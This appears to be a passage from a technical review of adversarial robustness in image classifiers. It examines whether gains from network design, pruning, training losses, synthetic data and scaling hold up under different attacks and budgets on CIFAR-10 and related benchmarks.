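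HYDRA does much better in the S2AP experiments. It cut the computation of ResNet-18 to a quarter by removing channels and kept 49.32 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as the dense network's 49.36. Halving the filters of every layer also cuts computation to about a quarter, because it halves both the inputs and the outputs of each convolution. The two studies therefore prune by similar amounts but report different losses of robustness. The S2AP figures for removing channels are also higher than those for removing single weights from the same ResNet-18, although choosing weights one by one gives the method more freedom. Piras and colleagues don't explain this, and the result needs confirmation. At a fifteenth of the original computation, HYDRA drops to 38.69 percent while HARP keeps 48.28, so the choice of layer ratios matters even more for channels than for single weights.

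## Do the gains hold when the attack changes?

Most of the gains in the previous sections come from tests at one budget, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, often with only one or two attacks. A design could do well in such a test because the attack happens to work poorly on it, even if it has just as many adversarial examples as other designs. Researchers have checked for this thoroughly by trying different white-box attacks at the training budget, but much less by trying other norms or attacks transferred from other networks.

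### Leads over one baseline under three attacks

Shihua Huang and colleagues attacked each network in their main comparison with PGD-20, a 40-step CW attack and AutoAttack. The table shows the lead, in points, of four networks over WRN-28-10, which needs a similar amount of computation. All the networks were trained with TRADES.

| Lead over WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, CW | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
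|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AdvRush | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| RACL | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | −3.1 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, RobustResNet-A1's lead hardly moves. Its accuracy is 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, and WRN-28-10's is 4.2 points lower.

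This is evidence against gradient masking in the new design. If masking had produced the lead, the gradient-free Square Attack would probably find adversarial examples that PGD missed, and the lead would shrink, as the A3 module's lead did.

However, a stable lead doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the lead would also stay the same if both networks masked their gradients to a similar degree or if all the attacks missed the same adversarial examples. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that can run out of queries before it finds an adversarial example. Shihua Huang and colleagues also used only standard attacks, but an attacker who knew the network's design could build an attack to exploit its weaknesses.

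The lead is less stable on CIFAR-100, where the four RobustResNets beat standard networks of similar computation by 2.8 to 4.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.5 to 2.9 under AutoAttack. The difference probably comes from the loss that PGD-20 uses. PGD-20 raises the cross-entropy, which it can do by spreading probability over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking the right one, whereas CW raises the score of the strongest wrong class directly. With a hundred classes, PGD-20 has more ways to raise the loss without causing a misclassification, and it seems to do this more on the RobustResNets. Gradient masking is an unlikely cause, because CW also follows gradients and the leads under it are already about as small as under AutoAttack.

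AdvRush's lead over WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 almost disappears under CW but returns under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would not produce this pattern. WRN-28-10's accuracy is 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW, while AdvRush's is only 0.4 points lower. The standard deviations are about 0.3 points for WRN-28-10 and 0.1 or less for AdvRush, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the change. AutoAttack is the more reliable test, but CW alone would have shown almost no gain.

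For the other two training losses, Shihua Huang and colleagues report results only under PGD-20 and CW. RobustResNet-A1's lead is again steady, at 5.2 points under PGD-20 and 5.1 under CW with standard adversarial training, and 1.7 and 1.5 with MART. The largest RobustResNet's lead with standard adversarial training grows from 4.9 points under PGD-20 to 7.3 under CW because its baseline, WRN-70-16, loses 3.6 points between the two attacks, while the other seven networks lose between 0.7 and 1.6.

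Across a wide range of designs, even a weak attack can give nearly the same ranking as a stronger one. For the 6,466 networks in NAS-RobBench-201, Yongtao Wu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.998 between accuracy under one-step FGSM and under PGD-20, both at 8/255. But these networks vary enormously in quality, so the correlation is little evidence that FGSM would correctly rank two good designs that are a percentage point apart.

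### HYDRA under more steps, more restarts and AutoAttack

Sehwag and colleagues checked whether pruning had left their networks with only apparent robustness. Their usual attack used 50 PGD steps and ten restarts, each from a different random starting point. They also tried up to 1,000 steps, with a step size of 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, each step moves a pixel value by 0.4 on the 0–255 scale, so 50 steps in the same direction total 20, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16. At every pruning ratio up to 99 percent, robust accuracy stayed nearly constant beyond a certain number of steps.

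More restarts also made little difference. With 100 restarts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points for the dense VGG-16 network and 0.6 points for the one pruned by 95 percent.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the dense network's accuracy from 51.9 to 48.3 percent and the pruned network's from 48.7 to 44.8 percent. Sehwag and colleagues give the second drop as 3.7 points, but their figures differ by 3.9. Pruning therefore lowers accuracy by 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack, so HYDRA preserves about as much robustness under AutoAttack as under PGD, the weaker attack. Piras and colleagues' benchmark showed that HYDRA also keeps its advantage over magnitude pruning under AutoAttack.

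This check covers only one kind of network on one dataset. HYDRA's pruned network most clearly beat the dense one with WRN-28-4 on SVHN, but that result was measured only with PGD. Piras and colleagues later tested the same combination with AutoAttack and got erratic results, though they used different training.

### Unstable training with TRADES

TRADES, the loss behind most of the comparisons above, can cause gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Jonathan Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 many times with the same settings but different random seeds. Some runs produced networks that looked robust under PGD but were not. The table compares two runs on CIFAR-100 with a TRADES coefficient of 3.

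| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable run | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network is more accurate on clean images and under PGD, but only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack doesn't use the network's weights, yet it lowers accuracy by more than 16 points further than PGD does, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

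Jonathan Li and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty in TRADES for outputs that change under attack. Training can reduce this penalty either by making the output hard to change or by making the loss surface so rugged that the training attack no longer finds harmful changes. In an unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images rose sharply and in some epochs exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which means the attack was helping the network classify the images.

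They detect such runs with a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that starts at image x⁰ and ends at xᵏ, with g as the gradient of the loss at xᵏ, it equals

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. For an image with only two values, a budget of 8 and a gradient of (3, −1), the first term is 8 × (3 + 1) = 32. If the attack has changed the values by 8 and −8, the second term is 24 + 8 = 32. FOSC is the first term minus the second, so it is zero. If the attack has changed them by −2 and −8, the second term is −6 + 8 = 2 and FOSC is 30. A high value means the attack has stopped at a point where, by this estimate, the loss could still rise a lot, which often happens when the gradient keeps changing direction.

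When FOSC passes a threshold, the proposed remedy adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds where training had gone wrong, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9 to 20.0 percent, about the same as in normal runs.

How often runs are unstable depends heavily on the settings. Jonathan Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With batches of 256 images on CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable at a coefficient of 1, seven at 3 and none at 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at a coefficient of 1, and none at 3 or 6. This may be why *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reported no masking in TRADES-trained networks.

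Shihua Huang and colleagues trained with a coefficient of 6, batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. With those three values, Jonathan Li and colleagues saw one unstable run in ten on CIFAR-100, but they kept the learning rate constant. When they lowered it during training, as Shihua Huang and colleagues did, all three runs at a coefficient of 6 were stable, although these runs used larger batches.

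The published RobustResNet results show no sign of unstable runs. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, every network scores 3.6 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. In Jonathan Li and colleagues' experiments, the average difference between PGD-10 and AutoAttack was 4.3 points for normal runs and 14.7 for unstable ones. Each score in the CIFAR-100 comparison averages three runs, so one unstable run would have widened the difference by about 3.5 points.

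Experiments that train with TRADES and test only with PGD are more likely to mistake gradient masking for robustness. Unstable runs scored on average 3.2 points higher under PGD-10 than normal ones, about as much as the RobustResNet block adds, so the effect of an unlucky seed could be mistaken for that of a better design. The common practice of choosing the training epoch with the best PGD accuracy increases this risk because it favours epochs in which masking occurs. Running Square Attack on the chosen network would catch most such cases, and repeating the training with other seeds would show whether the gain is typical.

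### Other perturbation budgets

Researchers vary the attack budget in two ways. Some train a separate network for each budget, which tests whether a method works against both weak and strong attackers. Others train a network for one budget and attack it at another.

Sehwag and colleagues varied the attack budget, testing VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. HYDRA beat magnitude pruning at both budgets, and its lead grew with the pruning ratio. They also trained sparse versions of a small network, VGG4, from scratch to see how the budget changes the effect of removing connections. With 75 percent of the connections missing, the network kept 79 percent of the dense network's robust accuracy at 2/255 and 74 percent at 8/255. It kept 92 percent of the clean accuracy. Sparsity therefore reduces robust accuracy by a larger share when the attack is stronger, at least in a network with fewer than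 half a million weights.

Yongtao Wu and colleagues ran the second experiment on five networks from their benchmark, all trained at 8/255. They grouped the designs by how many of a cell's six edges the "zero" operation removes and took the most robust design from each group.

| Removed edges | Clean (%) | PGD, 3/255 (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | PGD, 16/255 (%) | PGD, 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
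| 0 | 79.46 | 69.24 | 48.26 | 17.74 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 79.28 | 68.74 | 47.98 | 17.44 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 78.42 | 67.79 | 47.11 | 17.39 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 74.56 | 64.72 | 44.42 | 15.99 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 53.20 | 45.28 | 31.91 | 13.93 | 1.93 |

The designs rank in the same order for perturbations up to 16/255, but the differences between them shrink. The network with no removed edges leads the one with three by 4.5 points at 3/255, 3.8 at 8/255 and 1.8 at 16/255. At 32/255 accuracy is close to zero, and the design that was worst against smaller perturbations is slightly ahead. Any lead must eventually disappear, because a large enough perturbation defeats any classifier. All five networks reach zero accuracy by 255/255, as they should if their gradients aren't masked.

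A lead of 2.8 points at 8/255 doesn't imply the same lead at 4/255 or 16/255. Shihua Huang and colleagues tested only at 8/255, so how RobustResNet-A1's lead changes with the budget is an open question. Peng and colleagues' work on ImageNet is more informative because their recommended range of width-depth ratios was the same at every budget they tried.

### Norms and corruptions not used in training

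Changing the norm is a harder test than changing the radius. Adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255 changes each pixel value by at most 4. Under an L2 budget of 2, the attacker can instead move four values all the way from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged, or make smaller changes to more values.

The ImageNet comparisons described earlier are the best evidence on how designs perform when attacks change from L-infinity to L2. Under L2 attacks, RobArch-S's lead over ResNet-50 more than doubled, while the large transformer overtook the large ConvNeXt. Similar tests of RobustResNets, AdvRush and HYDRA's adversarially trained networks would show whether their gains extend beyond the L-infinity norm. HYDRA's results with randomised smoothing do concern an L2 budget, but they come from networks trained for that purpose.

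Evidence from other robust classifiers gives little reason to assume that the gains would hold under a different attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness over several norms for leading CIFAR-10 networks. It also cites an earlier benchmark of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Neither result isolates the effect of network design, but both suggest that success against one kind of attack is a poor predictor of worst-case robustness.

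Common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, are not caused by an attacker. Yongtao Wu and colleagues tested all 6,466 of their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, they compared the networks' ranking on corrupted images with their ranking under PGD at 8/255. The Spearman correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 for 14 of the corruptions, but −0.57 for reduced contrast.

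Yongtao Wu and colleagues conclude that searching their benchmark for adversarial robustness also secures robustness to such shifts. The correlations don't establish that, because clean accuracy ranks these networks almost exactly as PGD accuracy does. The link may only mean that networks which classify ordinary images badly also classify blurred ones badly. The result for contrast may have arisen because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in pixel values, and a severe loss of contrast shrinks the real differences between objects and background to that size. However, all the networks do badly at this level of contrast loss, so their ranking may not mean much.

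An attacker can also alter images that already differ from the training data. *OODRobustBench* (Lin Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 23 such shifts in the data and six kinds of attack not used in training. Across 706 networks with varied designs and training methods, it found an almost perfectly linear relation between performance on ordinary and on shifted data. Croce and colleagues had seen a similar trend in RobustBench, but for only 39 residual networks and three shifts. If a new design follows the same line, its gain on ordinary test images should carry over to shifted ones in some proportion. The trend may have exceptions, so the design itself still has to be tested on shifted data.

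### Black-box and transferred attacks

Black-box results for these designs come mostly from Square Attack. Shihua Huang and colleagues ran it on the RobustResNets as part of AutoAttack but don't report its result separately. Yongtao Wu and colleagues ran it at 3/255 on the five networks in the budget table. It was slightly weaker than PGD on four of them, as expected for an attack with less information about the network. On the design with four removed edges it was stronger, with accuracy of 44.3 percent under Square Attack and 45.3 percent under PGD. This gap is far below the 8-point difference that marks an unstable TRADES run, but it suggests that PGD works a little less well on very sparse cells.

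Another black-box method needs no queries to the target while it searches for adversarial examples. The attacker computes them on a network of their own and then tries them on the target. Design matters here in an unexpected way, because residual networks make especially good source networks. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the Skip Gradient Method, which changes how the attacker computes the gradient through each residual block. In simplified form, with F for the block's stack of convolutions, the method replaces the block's derivative with

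$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

A smaller γ gives the shortcuts more influence. With γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through the convolutions of three successive blocks is scaled to an eighth, while the part that follows the shortcuts keeps its full weight. The resulting adversarial examples transferred better in almost all cases tested, including to networks without residual blocks and to adversarially trained ones. A follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), also found that gradients from the shortcuts carry more of the information that transfers.

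These findings concern the network the attacker uses to compute the adversarial examples. Removing the shortcuts from a defended network would therefore give little protection, because the attacker could still use their own residual network. The findings also do not conflict with the evidence that shortcuts help under adversarial training, such as the skip connections in the most robust cells of NAS-RobBench-201.

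Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, so they would probably not lower the published accuracies of RobustResNets or HYDRA's pruned networks, but they would still be a useful check for gradient masking. If examples made on an ordinary residual network fooled a RobustResNet on images where PGD and AutoAttack had failed, its published robust accuracy would be too high.

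## Do the gains survive better training and more data?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually compare designs using short training runs. The most robust classifiers train for much longer and on far more images. Under these conditions, specialised residual networks are usually still more robust than standard ones, but in most cases the gap is smaller. On CIFAR-10, better training and more data have raised robust accuracy far more than better designs have.

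### RobustResNet-A1 under three recipes

RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network that combines the redesigned block with the RobustScaling rule, needs about as much computation per image as WRN-28-10. Shihua Huang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with three recipes. The first, basic recipe is 100 epochs of TRADES. The second runs for 400 epochs, averages the weights and adds CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The third adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images.

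| Recipe | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack (%) | RobustResNet-A1, AutoAttack (%) | Lead (points) | Share of WRN-28-10's errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic TRADES | 51.66 | 54.42 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Longer training, CutMix, weight averaging | 57.50 | 59.39 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 500,000 extra images | 62.80 | 63.70 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The new design's lead over the baseline falls by about two thirds. Some of this drop is expected, because a more accurate baseline leaves fewer errors to remove. But the share of the baseline's errors that the new design removes also falls by more than half.

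These leads come from subtracting figures across separate tables. Only the comparison under the basic recipe is controlled, because Shihua Huang and colleagues trained both networks themselves. For the other two recipes, they took WRN-28-10's results from papers by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Sven Gowal and their colleagues, whose training differed in some details.

With the 500,000 extra images, four published training methods gave WRN-28-10 between 59.53 and 62.80 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, so RobustResNet-A1's lead could be from 0.9 to 4.2 points, depending on which result is the baseline. The RobustResNet block specifies ReLU, while Rebuffi's team used the smooth activation SiLU, which beat ReLU under long training in Shihua Huang and colleagues' own tests. If RobustResNet-A1 kept ReLU in the longer runs, a version with SiLU might have a larger lead.

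The pattern is similar for the largest network in the series. RobustResNet-A4 beat WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points with the basic recipe and by 1.0 with the longer one, at 61.10 against 60.07 percent. (The text of the paper gives RobustResNet-A4 39.4 million parameters instead of 147 million, but that is its computation in billions of operations, misprinted as its size.)

With the basic recipe, RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points with a fourteenth of the parameters, but with longer training it trails by 0.7 points. The longer recipe added 7.3 points for WRN-70-16, 5.8 for WRN-28-10 and about 5 for each of the two RobustResNets. The saving in size is still large, since RobustResNet-A2 matches WRN-70-16 under the longer recipe with 39 million parameters and about a quarter of the computation.

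### The lead also depends on the loss

Changing the training loss can shrink the lead without any extra data or training time. For the next results, Shihua Huang and colleagues trained both networks with each loss under the basic recipe and tested them with a 40-step CW attack.

| Training loss | WRN-28-10, CW (%) | RobustResNet-A1, CW (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.97 | 56.06 | 5.1 |
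| TRADES | 53.15 | 55.72 | 2.6 |
| MART | 52.88 | 54.42 | 1.5 |

Compared with standard adversarial training, TRADES raises the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 2.2 points but slightly lowers that of RobustResNet-A1. MART raises it by 1.9 points for WRN-28-10 and lowers it by 1.6 for RobustResNet-A1. At all four network sizes, RobustResNet's lead over WRN is largest with standard adversarial training and smallest with MART.

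One possible reason is that the new design and the newer losses correct some of the same weaknesses, so each helps less when the other is already present. Another is that Shihua Huang and colleagues used the same coefficients for both designs, which may not suit them equally well.

The pattern is not universal. When Peng and colleagues redesigned ResNet-50, the gain was slightly larger with TRADES than with standard adversarial training.

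### What synthetic images add to an unchanged network

The largest recent gains came from synthetic training images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model called EDM to enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set. EDM had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they needed no outside photographs.

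They trained WRN-28-10 with different numbers of generated images and kept almost everything else constant. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, so the amount of computation did not change. When generated images were available, about 15,000 of the images in each epoch were real.

| Generated images | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack at the best epoch (%) | At the last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
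| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

A million generated images improve the same network by 9 points, about three times RobustResNet-A1's lead under the basic recipe, with no extra training compute. They also prevent robust overfitting. The network loses 9 points between its best epoch and its last without generated images, but practically nothing with half a million or more.

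Longer training helps once generated images are added. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69 to 67.31 percent. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best result, from 54.57 to 53.13 percent. A comparison that trains designs briefly on CIFAR-10 alone therefore partly measures how well each design performs with too little data.

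Extra data also increases the benefit of using a larger network. Under Shihua Huang and colleagues' basic recipe, WRN-70-16 is only 1.1 points more robust than WRN-28-10. With a million generated images and identical settings, Wang and colleagues measured a difference of 2.2 points. With 50 million images and long training, the difference was 3.5 points, although the larger network trained for 2,000 epochs and the smaller one for 1,600. Small networks apparently can't make full use of so many images.

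### The redesigned WRN-70-16 with 50 million images

The largest matched comparison of two designs is between a standard WRN-70-16 and RaWideResNet-70-16, a version that Peng and colleagues changed according to their rules for depth, width, stem and block. Both networks have about 267 million parameters. When trained with 50 million EDM-generated images, the redesigned network reached 71.07 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and the standard one reached 70.69 percent.

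The 0.38-point lead amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs of WRN-28-10. If WRN-70-16 varies similarly, the lead is probably real but small. Under PGD-20, a weaker attack, the lead is 1.39 points, which would have made the new design's benefit look more than three times as large.

The two training recipes may not match exactly. Wang and colleagues trained their network with batches of 1,024 images for 2,000 epochs. Peng and colleagues used the same method but don't state the batch size or number of epochs for their 50-million-image run. Their clean and AutoAttack figures for the standard network are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so they probably used the published network as their baseline instead of training a new one.

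For WRN-70-16, the redesign's lead falls from 1.94 points with standard adversarial training to 1.31 with a million generated images and 0.38 with 50 million. For WRN-28-10, the lead instead grows from 0.31 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone to 3.45 with a million generated images. If the 3.45-point figure is right, more data can make a design more useful.

However, this baseline is weak. The standard WRN-28-10 that Peng and colleagues trained reached 61.66 percent, while Wang and colleagues had measured 63.35 percent with the same number of generated images, batch size and epochs. The next table shows how the lead changes when Wang and colleagues' result is the baseline. All the networks were trained with a million generated images.

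| Network and dataset | Standard, trained alongside the redesign (%) | Standard, earlier published result (%) | Redesigned (%) | Lead over each baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 61.66 | 63.35 | 65.11 | 3.45 / 1.76 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.02 | 65.54 | 66.33 | 1.31 / 0.79 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 34.26 | 35.65 | 37.24 | 2.98 / 1.59 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 37.77 | 38.69 | 38.73 | 0.96 / 0.04 |

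Against the stronger baselines, the redesign's lead roughly halves for WRN-28-10 and disappears for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100. The activation function may explain part of the difference between the baselines. Wang and colleagues used SiLU in their standard networks. Peng and colleagues use ReLU by default, and switching to SiLU is one of the four changes in their redesign. If Peng and colleagues' standard networks used ReLU, the stronger baselines already include one of those changes, and the smaller leads measure what the other three add.

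Unreported training details can also matter. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 63.03 percent for WRN-28-10 with TRADES, 20 million EDM images, 400 epochs and batches of 512. Wang and colleagues measured 64.27 percent with the same stated settings. Two groups' results for the same network can therefore differ by more than a point, so a lead of that size is convincing only when the same group has trained both designs.

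### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match.

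They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. For images of a given quality, one of them has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants that control how quickly the loss falls as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E depend on image quality, so poor images limit what more data can achieve. The formula also predicted the results for two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it.

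The total training computation is close to 7,822 × N × D operations. For language models, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D. A rough calculation accounts for the difference:

- WRN-28-10 applies each weight at about 142 positions in an image on average, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition.
- A training step costs about three times as much as classifying an image, because it also has to compute gradients.
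- Attacking each image with ten PGD steps makes training about nine times as expensive as ordinary training.

The product of 142, 2, 3 and 9 is about 7,700.

With good images, the number of parameters that minimises the loss for a fixed amount of computation grows in proportion to the computation raised to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows in proportion to the computation raised to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large.

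By this rule, the WRN-70-16 that had reached 70.69 percent was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues could train the smaller WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on about 3.4 times as many image samples. It reached 71.59 percent, half a point more than RaWideResNet-70-16, with less than a third as many parameters and no redesigned blocks.

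The rule also predicts that a network half the best size needs only about 10 percent more training computation to reach the same loss. Shihua Huang and colleagues present RobustResNets' smaller parameter counts as an advantage of the design, but longer training on more data can evidently allow a similar reduction.

WRN-82-8 differs from WRN-70-16 in shape as well as in the amount of training data. It has 39 blocks and a total widening factor of 24, so depth's share, as the RobustScaling rule defines it, is 0.62, compared with 0.41 for WRN-70-16. That is closer to the rule's recommended 0.7, so some of the gain may come from the deeper, narrower shape. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas use only the number of parameters, so they can't distinguish the two effects.

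### What raised the CIFAR-10 record

Published results for large wide residual networks show that little of the progress came from changes in design. All of these results were measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, and none of the networks was trained on photographs from outside the dataset.

| Network | Main change | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2020) | None; CIFAR-10 images only | 57.14 |
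| WRN-70-16 (2021) | 100 million images from an older diffusion model | 66.11 |
| WRN-70-16 (2023) | 50 million images from EDM | 70.69 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | Redesigned network | 71.07 |
| WRN-82-8 (2024) | Smaller network, more training | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16 (2024) | Larger network, much more computation | 73.71 |

WRN-70-16 gained 13.6 points as its training data and settings improved, with no change to its layout, while Peng and colleagues' redesign added 0.4 points. The best network of mid-2024, WRN-94-16, has standard blocks and was trained on 500 million image samples. Bartoldson and colleagues knew of the redesign but chose standard networks because many other researchers use them. They did not test whether the redesign would have raised their record.

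Network size affected the leaderboard even before this. In December 2022, RobustResNet-A1 trained with the 500,000 extra photographs ranked seventh on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The six entries above it all used WRN-70-16 or the even larger WRN-106-16.

Scaling alone is unlikely to make these networks much more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. They estimate that getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network needed. Better designs could reduce the computation required, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend pursuing improved architectures and more efficient training.

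The limit seems to come partly from the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 had misclassified. If they would have recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 percent. The team judged that 727 of the misclassified images no longer clearly showed their original class, because the attack had made them ambiguous or turned them into convincing pictures of a different class. Without these images, WRN-94-16's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent.

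The human estimate came from only three participants, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, the estimate agrees with the predicted limit, which suggests that no design should be expected to reach 100 percent at this perturbation budget.

### Architecture, pretraining and optimisation in fine-tuning

These results all concern networks trained from random weights. People with only a small dataset more often take a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it adversarially. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares the choices involved in this fine-tuning across a much wider range of networks.

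The study covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids that combine convolution with attention. It fine-tuned each network on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite pictures, with either standard adversarial training or TRADES. Fine-tuning updated all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for 5 epochs, or only the final layer for 50 epochs. The study tuned the training settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations.

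Training used attacks within an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The tests measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under AutoAttack with L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets. The study adds up the resulting 30 accuracies for each network. The table compares a few of the best results, with each total divided by 30 to give an average. Except in the last two rows, the networks differ in only one respect.

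| Choice | Networks compared | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | ConvNeXt: 25–30 million against 80–90 million parameters | 50.2 against 66.0 |
| Loss | EdgeNeXt, small: standard adversarial training against TRADES | 42.9 against 48.9 |
| Pretraining data | ConvNeXt, tiny: three versions of ImageNet | 50.2 to 55.0 |
| Type of network | Best large hybrid against best large convolutional network | 62.9 against 66.0 |
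| Fine-tuning | Best network with 5 epochs, final layer only, and full 50 epochs | 41, 43 and 66 |

Network size and thorough fine-tuning have the largest effects, at 16 points or more. The loss and the pretraining data each change the average by about 5 or 6 points, and the type of network changes it by 3. These comparisons come from the top of the rankings, so they show how much each choice can matter, not its average effect over all 1,440 combinations.

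Network type still matters in the full results. A convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets, and large convolutional and hybrid networks beat large transformers on average. Among small networks, hybrids were significantly better than convolutional networks. The benefit of a design again depended on the loss. TRADES improved on standard adversarial training for convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference to transformers, and its advantage grew with network size.

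The value of adversarial pretraining depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet took the top three places after 5 epochs of fine-tuning, and again when fine-tuning changed only the final layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, behind networks pretrained on clean images.

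## Can a design be robust without adversarial training?

Almost all the networks compared so far were trained on attacked images, so their results measure what a design adds to adversarial training. A stronger claim is that the right design could replace that training. Standard convolutional networks with ordinary training lose nearly all their accuracy under perturbations of 8/255, and several designs seemed to do better only because they made the attack less effective. Networks that limit how much any change to the input can alter the output are provably robust, but only against much smaller perturbations.

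### Ordinary training across a whole search space

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked 6,466 distinct networks trained for 200 epochs on clean images only. Yongtao Wu and colleagues later trained the same architectures adversarially for NAS-RobBench-201. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD (APGD) with 100 steps, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

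The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, where the attacker can change each pixel value by a single level. The top row shows the best score in the whole search space for each column, so its figures may come from different networks. The other rows are averages over 100 runs of a search.

| Attacks at 1/255 | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
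| Best score of any network | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Local search for clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Local search for accuracy under FGSM | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

This tiny budget cuts the accuracy of a good ordinary network from about 95 to 19 percent under APGD. Searching for a more robust architecture recovers only 4.4 points. After adversarial training, the best design in the same space kept 69 percent accuracy under PGD at 3/255, while no network trained without it exceeded 59 percent even at 1/255.

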